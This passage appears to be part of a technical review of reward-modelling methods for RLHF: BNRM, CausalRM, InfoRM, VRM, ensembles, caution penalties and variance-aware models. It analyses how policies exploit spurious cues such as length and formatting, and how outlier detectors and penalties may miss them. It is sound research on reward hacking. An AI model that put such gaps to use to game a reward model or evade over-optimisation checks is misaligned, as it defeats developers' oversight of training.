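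A model with few active factors can plausibly ignore incidental details, such as a phrase that happened to appear in a few winning responses, because it has less room for them and they do little to predict other judgements. But a systematic bias improves the fit throughout the dataset, just as a real quality does, and the loss contains no term that distinguishes the two.

The gradient shows when a factor's weight can stay at zero. Leaving aside the noise and the KL terms, one comparison changes the log-likelihood at the rate

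$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial \Phi_k} = (1-P)\,\big(\theta_k^+ - \theta_k^-\big)$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. Suppose that longer responses win 70% of comparisons and always have one more unit of the length factor. If the other factors already lead the model to predict that the longer response wins 70% of the time, the average gradient is zero and length can keep a weight of zero. If they lead it to predict only 60%, the average gradient is $0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.10$, so training raises the weight of length.

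Sparsity can therefore remove length if the other factors, such as thoroughness, fully explain why longer responses win. If annotators also favour length for its own sake, giving length some weight improves the fit. Even when thoroughness is the whole explanation, a sparse model may keep length and drop thoroughness if length predicts the winner equally well.

### What BNRM's factors contain

To show how the weights affect rankings, Duan and colleagues identified two groups of test pairs. In 1,936 pairs (64.9% of the test set), the factors $\theta$ already favoured the preferred response, and the weights $\Phi$ widened the margin. In another 761 pairs (25.5%), the factors alone would have ranked the pair wrongly, and near-zero weights suppressed the misleading factors.

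These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Together they cover 90.4% of the test set, but the model averages only 72.5% on RewardBench, the source of the factor activations that Duan and colleagues plot. Unless the counts come from another test set, some of the amplified or corrected pairs must still be in the wrong order. The paper also doesn't count the pairs that the weights changed from right to wrong, so the net benefit is unknown. Ranking pairs by $\theta$ alone also depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because doubling a factor and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are unique only up to order and scale.

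The descriptions of individual factors give a more direct test. Duan and colleagues took the 20 factors with the largest global weights and had GPT-5 describe them from the responses that activated them most. They print three of the descriptions:

| Factor | Global weight | What activates it, according to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 343 | 0.0302 | Needless refusals, harmful instructions and low-effort answers |
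| 238 | 0.0293 | Very short answers, including stock refusals |
| 491 | 0.0289 | Step-by-step writing with numbered lists and subheadings |

According to GPT-5, factor 491 captures instructional style more than factual depth or correctness. It is the kind of formatting cue that sparsity was supposed to suppress, yet it is among the most heavily weighted factors in the model. A policy trained against BNRM would therefore have some incentive to number its steps whether or not this made them clearer. Duan and colleagues cite factors 238 and 491 as examples of correctly captured preference signals that the global weights amplify. Factor 343 is stranger, since the response that activates it most is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its weight is positive, so such refusals gain reward from it, though BNRM can still rank them low if better answers gain more from other factors.

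### A latent for the causes of preference

CausalRM separates the factors by encoding them in two Gaussian latent vectors rather than by relying on sparsity. Its encoder computes both vectors from the network's internal representation $h$ of a prompt and response. The causal latent $z^c$, with 128 entries, is meant to hold whatever determines preference, and the non-causal latent $z^{nc}$, with 512 entries, the rest, such as length and style. A linear head computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Training uses random draws from the latent distributions, but the finished model scores each response with the mean of $z^c$.

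Hiding $z^{nc}$ from the reward head would achieve nothing if the encoder put everything into $z^c$, so Yang and colleagues add further terms to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^c_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}^c_{\text{KL}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

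- The KL terms pull each latent towards a standard Gaussian prior, which limits how much information it carries. Both have a coefficient of 0.001.
- The reconstruction term trains a decoder to recover $h$ from the two latents together. The encoder then can't simply discard what it keeps out of $z^c$. The coefficient is 0.001.
- The adversarial term, with a coefficient of 0.05, trains a second head to predict the winner from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of this head's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The head therefore learns to use any information about the winner in $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to remove it.

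The adversarial term separates information by whether it predicts the winner, not by whether it causes the preference. Suppose again that longer responses win 70% of comparisons. Length helps the adversarial head predict the winner, so the encoder learns to remove it from $z^{nc}$. The preference loss favours putting length into $z^c$, the latent that sets the reward, because length helps to predict the winner there too. The reconstruction loss also favours this, because $h$ contains length and $z^{nc}$ can no longer supply it.

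Only the KL term on $z^c$ works against this, and it is too weak to keep out such a cue. With a coefficient of 0.001, the $(2p-1)^2$ threshold from the simplified VRM admits any cue that predicts the winner more than about 52% of the time. The design should work better on properties unrelated to the labels, which an ordinary reward model might pick up by accident.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that the causal latent can be recovered. It assumes data from several environments that differ only in their spurious cues, such as one website where people prefer long answers and another where they don't. It also assumes that the learned latent has the same distribution in every environment, which rules out a latent that depends on length, because its distribution would differ between the websites. But the training loss doesn't compare environments, so it doesn't enforce this second assumption.

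### What the ablations support

CausalRM did better in experiments than this analysis suggests. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones as a spurious cue. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so relying on it could only make a model's predictions worse.

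The table gives the accuracy of CausalRM with each part removed, on mathematical problems and on dialogue with the planted phrase. The "New" columns give accuracy on datasets other than the training dataset.

| Version | Mathematics | Mathematics, new | Dialogue with phrase | Dialogue with phrase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Without reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
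| Without the adversarial head | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| Without the KL term on $z^c$ | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| Without the KL term on $z^{nc}$ | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| Without either KL term | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| One latent instead of two | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |

Every part appears to help, and the adversarial head helps on all four tests. Removing the head also made the reward more sensitive to length on mathematical problems. When Yang and colleagues grouped responses by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards was 0.03 with the head and 0.13 without it.

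The comparison with a single latent should be the most important, because it tests whether dividing the representation helps. But the single-latent figures are identical to those of InfoRM, a baseline that also has one latent and that Yang and colleagues ran with a KL coefficient of 0.1. They used 0.001 for CausalRM and say its accuracy already suffers at 0.01. Some or all of the apparent benefit of two latents could therefore come from a KL penalty a hundred times weaker.

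The other rows raise doubts about the explanation. They fit a clean separation of causes from cues no better than they fit a training procedure that becomes unstable when parts are removed. The reward head never receives $z^{nc}$, yet removing the KL term on that latent lowered mathematics accuracy by 6.1 points, more than removing any other single part. The effect must come through the language model that both latents share, since the reversed gradient also changes its parameters. Several of the reduced versions did worse on mathematics than an ordinary BT model, which has none of these parts and scored 67.9% and 83.0%. Without either KL term, accuracy on the planted phrase fell below chance.

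The resistance to the planted phrase may arise because the reversed gradient weakens whatever a simple head can easily read from the shared model, and a fixed phrase is very easy to read. The gradient might leave intact qualities that take more processing to recognise. Measuring how well a simple classifier detects the phrase from $h$, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ during training could test this explanation.

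Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward responds to correctness, which should matter, by changing only the final answer in solutions to mathematical problems. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the BT model. When they replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, it raised the reward in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. This is good evidence that $z^c$ contains the correctness of the answer, although it doesn't show that $z^c$ contains nothing else. The extra parts lengthened training only from 6.2 to 6.5 hours.

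### Fixed weights and prompt-dependent weights

BNRM's global weights and CausalRM's reward head are the same for every prompt, while VRM's objective weights change with the prompt. Fixed weights have an advantage against a cue that never deserves credit, because a factor that BNRM gives zero weight has zero weight on every prompt. VRM's weight head could give such a cue little weight on most prompts but a large weight on some, and a policy trained on those prompts could exploit it.

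Prompt-dependent weights are more useful for properties that matter only sometimes. If a user asks for a 1,000-word essay, length becomes part of the task, and VRM could give it more weight. BNRM would have to learn a separate factor for matching the requested length, which is possible because its network takes the prompt as input when computing $\theta$. CausalRM could do the same within $z^c$.

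Because the weights are fixed, the factors themselves have to distinguish requests that should be refused from those that shouldn't, so BNRM needs one factor for appropriate refusals and another for needless ones. Factor 343 suggests that it doesn't always manage this, because the factor responds to both needless refusals and harmful instructions and gives both the same positive weight.

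## Compressed representations and uncertainty penalties

InfoRM, the single-latent baseline in CausalRM's experiments, limits how much of the text the reward can depend on. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (*InfoRM*, 2024) derived its loss from the information bottleneck, a method for learning a representation that keeps what is needed to predict a target and discards the rest of the input. An extended version from October 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also uses the latent vector during policy training to detect and penalise over-optimised responses. VRM's loss has nearly the same form as InfoRM's, but VRM has no such penalty.

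### The information bottleneck

The outcome of a comparison contains little information. If both responses are equally likely to win, learning the winner removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty, while the text of the two responses can contain hundreds of nats. A reward model could therefore learn to rely on many irrelevant details in the text.

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $X$ is the text of a comparison, $S$ the latent representation and $C$ the annotator's choice, the bottleneck objective is

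$$\max \; I(S;C) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid C)$$

The term $I(S;C)$ is what the representation reveals about the choice, and $I(X;S \mid C)$ is what it reveals about the text beyond that. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each extra nat. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the policy's objective.) Neither term has a formula that a computer could evaluate for long texts, so Miao and colleagues replace the objective with a lower bound:

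1. The encoder sees only the text, so $I(X;S) = I(S;C) + I(X;S \mid C)$. Replacing $I(X;S \mid C)$ with the larger $I(X;S)$ gives a lower bound. For small $\beta$, this has almost the same effect as changing $\beta$ slightly.
2. For any predictor $q$, $I(S;C)$ is at least the average of $\log q(C \mid S)$ plus a constant. InfoRM uses the Bradley-Terry formula as the predictor.
3. $I(X;S)$ is at most the average KL divergence from the encoder's output to any fixed distribution. InfoRM uses a standard Gaussian.

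For one comparison, InfoRM therefore maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(g(s^+) - g(s^-)\big) - \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(s^+) + \mathrm{KL}(s^-)\big]$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are random draws of the latent vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, $g$ is a small neural network that turns each into a reward, and $\mathrm{KL}(s)$ is the divergence of a latent vector's distribution from the standard Gaussian. The vectors have 128 or 256 entries. In the extended paper's tests on Llama 2, the best value of $\beta$ was 0.1.

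The bottleneck discards features that don't predict the choice well enough to outweigh the compression penalty, including weakly predictive spurious cues. The threshold derived earlier for a simplified VRM also applies to InfoRM with a linear decoder. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bottleneck removes cues that predict the winner less than about 66% of the time and keeps stronger ones. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than those trained with a BT model, which is consistent with InfoRM relying less on length.

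### VRM as a bottleneck with two latent vectors

VRM's ELBO, like InfoRM's objective, is a Bradley-Terry log-likelihood minus KL terms to fixed priors. The ELBO has an extra KL term for $w$, and all its KL terms have a coefficient of 1. If $w$ were fixed, the ELBO would be InfoRM's objective with $\beta = 1$. VRM can therefore be read as an information bottleneck with a second latent vector that depends only on the prompt. The KL term on $w$ limits how much information the weights can carry about the prompt, just as the terms on $z$ limit how much the features can carry about the text.

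This reading gives a simple explanation of why VRM's printed objective favours posterior collapse. The latent vectors depend on the choice only through the text, so they can't contain more information about the choice than about the text. With a coefficient of 1, each nat of information about the text adds one nat to the penalty and improves the prediction by at most one nat, so the best solution is to retain nothing. InfoRM avoids this by using a much smaller coefficient.

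The bottleneck doesn't explain why VRM should separate weights from features. With a linear decoder, a different encoder could compute the weighted sum itself and store the result in a single entry of $z$, leaving $w$ and all the other entries at their priors. The model would then predict choices about as well, usually with a smaller penalty. Something other than the bottleneck, such as the supervision loss, has to keep the weights separate.

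### Over-optimised responses as outliers

InfoRM's latent vectors retain more information than the score alone, which is necessary for detecting over-optimisation because an exploitative response and an excellent one can have the same score. Miao and colleagues compared the vectors of responses written before and after reinforcement learning, and found that over-optimised responses tended to lie far from anything the reference policy had written.

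Their 2024 detection statistic, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the trained policy's responses into clusters in latent space. It multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from the reference policy, then adds up the results. For example, if 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and another 10 form one at a distance of 8, the index is $18 + 80 = 98$. When the researchers trained a policy against a BT model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They acknowledge that the warning comes with some delay and that computing the index requires running the models on test prompts.

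The extended version replaces this index with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is relative to the spread of a reference group:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of the reference policy's responses. Suppose two latent entries are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first entry has a distance of 1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second has a distance of 4. Both have a Euclidean distance of 2, which would make them seem equally unusual.

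If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a reference response would be at least this far away. In the example, this probability is 61% for the first response and 0.03% for the second. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's responses for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. With 128 latent entries, a typical reference response has a distance of about 11.3, and the probability falls below 1% at a distance of about 13.0.

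The threshold may not flag exactly 1% of ordinary responses. The researchers remove extreme reference responses to make the distribution more Gaussian, which reduces its estimated spread and makes ordinary responses look more unusual. They also transform the latent vectors, which makes over-optimised responses stand out more.

### How well outliers track over-optimisation

Responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained policy's other responses, which mostly overlapped with the reference responses. This pattern appeared with all four language models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on all 15 datasets. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate the groups clearly. The pattern was much less reliable in the latent space of an ordinary reward model, where many outliers were normal responses.

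This evidence is broad but consists mainly of plots. The extended paper doesn't report what share of over-optimised responses the test catches or what share of good responses it wrongly flags. GPT-4's instructions also defined over-optimisation narrowly, as severe repetition, needless caution or straying from the question. A confident falsehood would not count, and it might look ordinary in latent space.

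InfoRM's low MOP during its own policy training is even weaker evidence. MOP measures outliers in InfoRM's latent space, so if InfoRM overrated ordinary-looking responses, the reward would rise without raising the MOP. MOP is more informative about policies trained against other reward models. When the researchers used it to decide when to stop training a policy against a BT model, the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty, according to GPT-4.

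### A penalty on distance

The extended paper also subtracts the distance from the reward during policy training:

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(x,y)$$

The researchers call this information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularisation. In their tests on Llama 2, a coefficient $\gamma$ of 0.1 worked best. IBL penalises a departure from the reference policy only if it moves the latent vector, whereas the usual KL penalty applies to any wording that the reference policy would rarely produce, even if the meaning is the same.

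InfoRM computes the reward from the same vector, so a policy can't raise its reward without moving the vector. But the policy can move the vector in directions where the reference responses vary widely, and the penalty there is small. For example, if the vector encodes length and the reference policy writes both short and long answers, a fairly long answer is not an outlier.

To test IBL, the researchers trained policies on InfoRM's reward with IBL, a KL penalty or no penalty. GPT-4 then compared their responses on two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one of ordinary requests for help and one designed to elicit harmful answers. The table shows the IBL policy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

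| Language model | Against no penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against no penalty, harmfulness prompts | Against KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against KL penalty, harmfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |

IBL helped most on the harmfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some over-optimisation late in training. The KL penalty worked almost as well there but did much worse on the helpfulness prompts, where there was less over-optimisation to prevent. This supports the researchers' argument that the KL penalty also restricts harmless changes. GPT-4 was the judge throughout, so the results would not reflect any flaw that GPT-4 overlooks.

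### Pessimism and ensembles

The distance penalty is a form of pessimism, an approach from reinforcement learning that subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reward. This counteracts the tendency of maximisation to select responses whose value the reward model has overestimated. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on 90 of them and 1.5 on the other 10. On average, the highest score among the 90 is about 0.7 points too high, and the highest among the 10 is about 2.3 points too high. Best-of-n will therefore usually select one of the 10 responses on which the reward model is least accurate.

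An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows:

| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.97 |
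| B | 0.8, 2.6, 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.52 |

B scores higher under the average, but A scores higher under the two pessimistic rules, which use the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance. If a policy is trained with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces B about 160,000 times as often as A under the average, but A about 8,000 times as often as B when half the variance is subtracted.

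Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Disagreement reveals errors that differ between models, but models trained on the same comparisons can share a spurious cue. If all three models in the table had learned to add 1.5 points for padding, every score for a padded response would rise by 1.5 and the variance would stay the same.

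Pessimism also didn't consistently improve the ensembles in the extended InfoRM experiments. Policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with each kind of ensemble, and the margins allow the ensembles to be compared indirectly. Using the lowest score came closest to InfoRM on both Llama models, while simple averaging came closest on Mistral and Qwen. The methods can also be combined. In the 2024 experiments, an ensemble with InfoRM beat the ensemble alone on the helpfulness prompts, winning 48.7% of comparisons and losing 15.6%.

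### Estimating uncertainty with one reward model

Running several reward models is expensive, so it would be useful to get an uncertainty estimate from one. The extended InfoRM paper argues that the Mahalanobis distance provides this. Its proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top h$ of fixed features $h$, and considers every set of weights that fits the comparisons reasonably well. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives a response is

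$$\hat\theta^\top h - \rho \sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best estimate of the weights and $\rho$ sets how far the weights may differ from it. The penalty is large when a response has features that varied little in the training data, because the comparisons then say little about their weights. Measuring the features relative to their average turns the square root into the Mahalanobis distance.

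The paper's claim that the two methods are theoretically equivalent holds only under the proof's assumptions. InfoRM's decoder is a neural network, not a weighted sum, and its encoder can make errors that uncertainty about $\theta$ doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that the responses in the preference data come from the reference policy. That is often roughly true, but not when developers use a public dataset of responses written by other models.

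In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) freeze the reward model and train a smaller network to reproduce one of its internal layers on typical responses. They use the smaller network's error as an estimate of uncertainty, because the error should be larger on unfamiliar responses. They subtract the squared error from the reward and call this caution, in contrast to curiosity, where some reinforcement-learning methods reward such errors to encourage exploration.

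They tested it with best-of-$n$, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate up to 512 responses per problem. The problems had known answers, so accuracy served as the gold reward. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
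|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the losses at large $n$ on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. However, ignoring the reward and picking the response with the smallest prediction error (last column) did best on the two tests whose problems the predictor had not seen, and nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K. The reward model was such a poor guide to correctness that choosing the most typical response was often better. The results show that caution can limit the damage from a bad reward model, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would add to a good one.

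When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at $n = 512$ was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. This suggests that a reward model's internal representation contains useful information about which of its scores to distrust. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, by a margin that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$, though they describe the assumptions as strong.

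Best-of-n is an easier test than policy training because the policy generating the responses never changes. With PPO, the policy could learn to produce responses with high rewards and small prediction errors. Pessimism also can't correct the reward model's mistakes on familiar responses. For example, if the training data contain many long answers, padded answers can look typical.

### What reaches the policy in VRM

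Liu and colleagues describe neither an uncertainty penalty nor a test for outliers, although VRM might seem well suited to pessimism because it infers distributions over its latent vectors. VRM reduces these distributions to a single score for PPO, and that score doesn't show when the policy has left the region covered by the training data.

Subtracting the reward's standard deviation from its average might not fix the problem. In the earlier example, the careful answer about mixing medicines had a feature with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gave an average reward of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Suppose the policy finds a strange answer for which the encoder outputs a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation of 0.5. Its average reward is 2.29, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.22 for the careful answer and 1.53 for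 the strange one, so the strange answer still scores much higher.

VRM's loss applies only to the training examples, so the encoder's standard deviation need not increase on unfamiliar text. The standard deviation describes how precisely the encoder specifies a feature, not how familiar the response is. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) proposes inferring a latent vector for each user and using its distribution to estimate uncertainty and choose which comparisons to request. That uncertainty is likewise about what the user wants, not how familiar the response is, so it could be low even when a policy produces a bizarre response for a user whose preferences are well known.

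A distance penalty like InfoRM's would be more promising, because VRM's features have the same Gaussian prior. If the feature means of the reference responses were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the careful answer would have a distance of 1 and the strange one a distance of 4. Any coefficient above 0.57 would then give the careful answer the higher penalised reward. The penalty would have to use $z$, because $w$ is the same for every response to a prompt and so can't be used to detect an unusual response. Without such a penalty, PPO receives average rewards of 0.57 for the careful answer and 2.29 for the strange one, and trains the policy towards the strange answer.

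## What preference data and the generalisation bound can establish

Liu and colleagues present VRM as a model of how people reach a judgement and support it with a theorem about its error on new comparisons. VRM can recover the hidden steps only if preference data contain enough information about them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if changing its value would always change the distribution of the data. In a BT reward model, predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so the difference is identifiable but the scores themselves are not.

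### Different weights, same predictions

VRM's objective weights are much less constrained. The decoder can undo any swap of entries in $w$, so comparisons can't determine which entry stands for safety. Even if the entries' labels are fixed, comparisons can't determine how much safety counts.

The first row of the table repeats the earlier example with a linear decoder. The other two rows use different weights, with the features rescaled to compensate.

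| Weights (safety, helpfulness) | Features of A | Features of B | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | (−1, 2) | (2, 0.5) | −0.10 | 1.55 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.4, 1.2) | (2.8, 0.3) | −0.10 | 1.55 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (−2.33, 0.86) | (4.67, 0.21) | −0.10 | 1.55 |

All three versions predict that B wins 84% of the time, although the last one gives helpfulness more than twice the weight of safety. The feature head takes the prompt as input, so it can rescale the features differently for each prompt, and more comparisons would not reveal this. High accuracy therefore can't confirm that $w$ holds the weights people apply. This ambiguity also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy barely changed when they stopped supervising $w$.

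The KL penalty does distinguish the three versions, because it increases with the size of the features. Counting only the feature means, the penalty in this example is lowest at a safety weight of 0.65, which happens to be close to 0.7. But a judge whose true weights and features were those in the last row would produce the same rewards, and the penalty would again be lowest at 0.65. If the features were fixed in advance, as the attribute scores are in ArmoRM, varied comparisons could determine the weights.

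How features are assigned to the entries of $z$ is also ambiguous. Suppose $z^1$ encodes coherence and $z^2$ encodes relevance. The encoder could replace them with $(z^1 + z^2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z^1 - z^2)/\sqrt{2}$, which each mix the two qualities, and the decoder could convert them back. This transformation rotates the axes by 45 degrees and reflects one of them. Rotation and reflection leave the standard Gaussian prior unchanged, so if the two entries have equal standard deviations, the KL penalty stays the same too.

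Researchers call the attempt to separate such factors disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement is impossible without labels unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data. In experiments, they could not identify the well-disentangled models without supervision, and more disentanglement did not seem to reduce the data needed for later tasks.

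VRM has some supervision, so the theorem doesn't rule out its success. But a preference label concerns only the total reward, and the target used to supervise $w$ reflects a response's strengths more than a judge's priorities. Locatello and colleagues recommend making the role of supervision explicit and looking for concrete benefits of disentanglement. For VRM, the benefit would be a reward that is harder to exploit, which researchers have to measure directly.

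### Reward variance and anchor labels

Some reward models predict a distribution of rewards for each response and use its spread to represent disagreement among people. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), each response has a Gaussian reward with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that the first response wins is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

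where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A BT model can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together, while this model can also increase $s$.

Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and response B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The formula gives a probability of $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, that A is preferred. Multiplying all four numbers by five gives the same probability. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot determine this common scale. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the scale could differ between prompts without affecting any prediction.

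The missing scale matters if a developer uses the variance to make the reward pessimistic. Subtracting $s^2$ from $r$ gives 1.36 for A and 0.64 for B on the original scale, but −6 and −4 after multiplying by five. The two versions of the model make the same prediction for every comparison, but the first would train the policy towards A and the second towards B. If the developer subtracts $s$ instead, rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but the size of the reward relative to the policy's KL penalty is still arbitrary.

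Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual responses. Each anchor label records whether the response's utility exceeds a threshold, with $\tau_1$ lower than $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 93.3% of the time and the upper one 30.9% of the time. The inverse normal values are 1.5 and −0.5, so $s = 1$ and $r = 0.5$. The lower threshold alone would not determine $r$ and $s$, because $r = 2$ and $s = 2$ also give 93.3%.

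In simulations, the model with two anchors recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained only on preferences did not. But real preference datasets rarely have such labels, so Fang and colleagues construct them from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. They centre the scores and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile.

These constructed labels don't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires the labels to come from the same noisy utility as the comparisons, so a divisive response should exceed a threshold for some people and not for others. If a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, each response always exceeds a given threshold or never does, and fitting those labels perfectly would push $s$ towards zero. In practice, $s$ probably combines disagreement among annotators, which the model learns from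 split votes on comparisons, with uncertainty about the other model's score. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies than their baselines, but this does not show that $s$ measures disagreement alone.

Variational In-Context Reward Modeling, from *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, shows how far the designers' settings can determine a confidence estimate. It predicts a Beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ means more confidence. The training loss has its minimum at

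$$\tau^* = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda(N)}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the parameters of the prior, $N$ is the number of example preferences in the input, and $\lambda(N) = \lambda/N$ is the KL weight. With a uniform prior and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best concentration is 4 for one example and 34 for sixteen, whatever the examples contain. If identical comparisons came with conflicting labels, the best $\mu$ would change but the best $\tau$ would not. A real network may not reach this minimum for every input, but its training pulls the confidence towards a number that the designers chose.

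### Whose preferences the comparisons record

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues call information hidden context if it affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, as the annotator's identity can be. Without the annotator's identity, a BT model has to summarise everyone's choices in a single score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the dataset compares every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by average win rate in such a dataset, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A. The scores average over the annotators and over the alternatives in the dataset.

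The comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* warns that the reward model will therefore ignore a minority's preferences if most people weakly prefer an outcome that severely harms that minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each response, which could help developers detect hidden context and avoid responses that some people would find very bad.

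A distribution still doesn't show which preferences are held by the same user. Suppose half the users choose concise answers 90% of the time and the other half choose detailed answers 90% of the time. Overall, concise answers win half of the comparisons, just as they would if every user chose at random. One comparison per user can't distinguish these populations. With two comparisons per user, a user's choices would match 82% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the random one.

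Variational Preference Learning uses this extra information. Its encoder receives several comparisons $D_h$ from the same annotator $h$, including the choices, and infers a latent vector $u$ for that person. (The original notation is $z$, which in VRM means the features of a response.) Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(u \mid D_h)}\big[\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u \mid D_h) \,\|\, p(u)\big)$$

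In the divided population, one choice of a concise answer raises the probability that the user belongs to the concise group from 50% to 90%, and three such choices raise it to 99.9%. The dataset needs to record which comparisons came from the same person, but not that person's age, nationality or other attributes. Researchers can check the latent vector by using it to predict the same person's further choices, so it needn't have a recognisable meaning. Comparisons don't determine the scale of each user's rewards well, so the method rescales the rewards before training a policy for many users.

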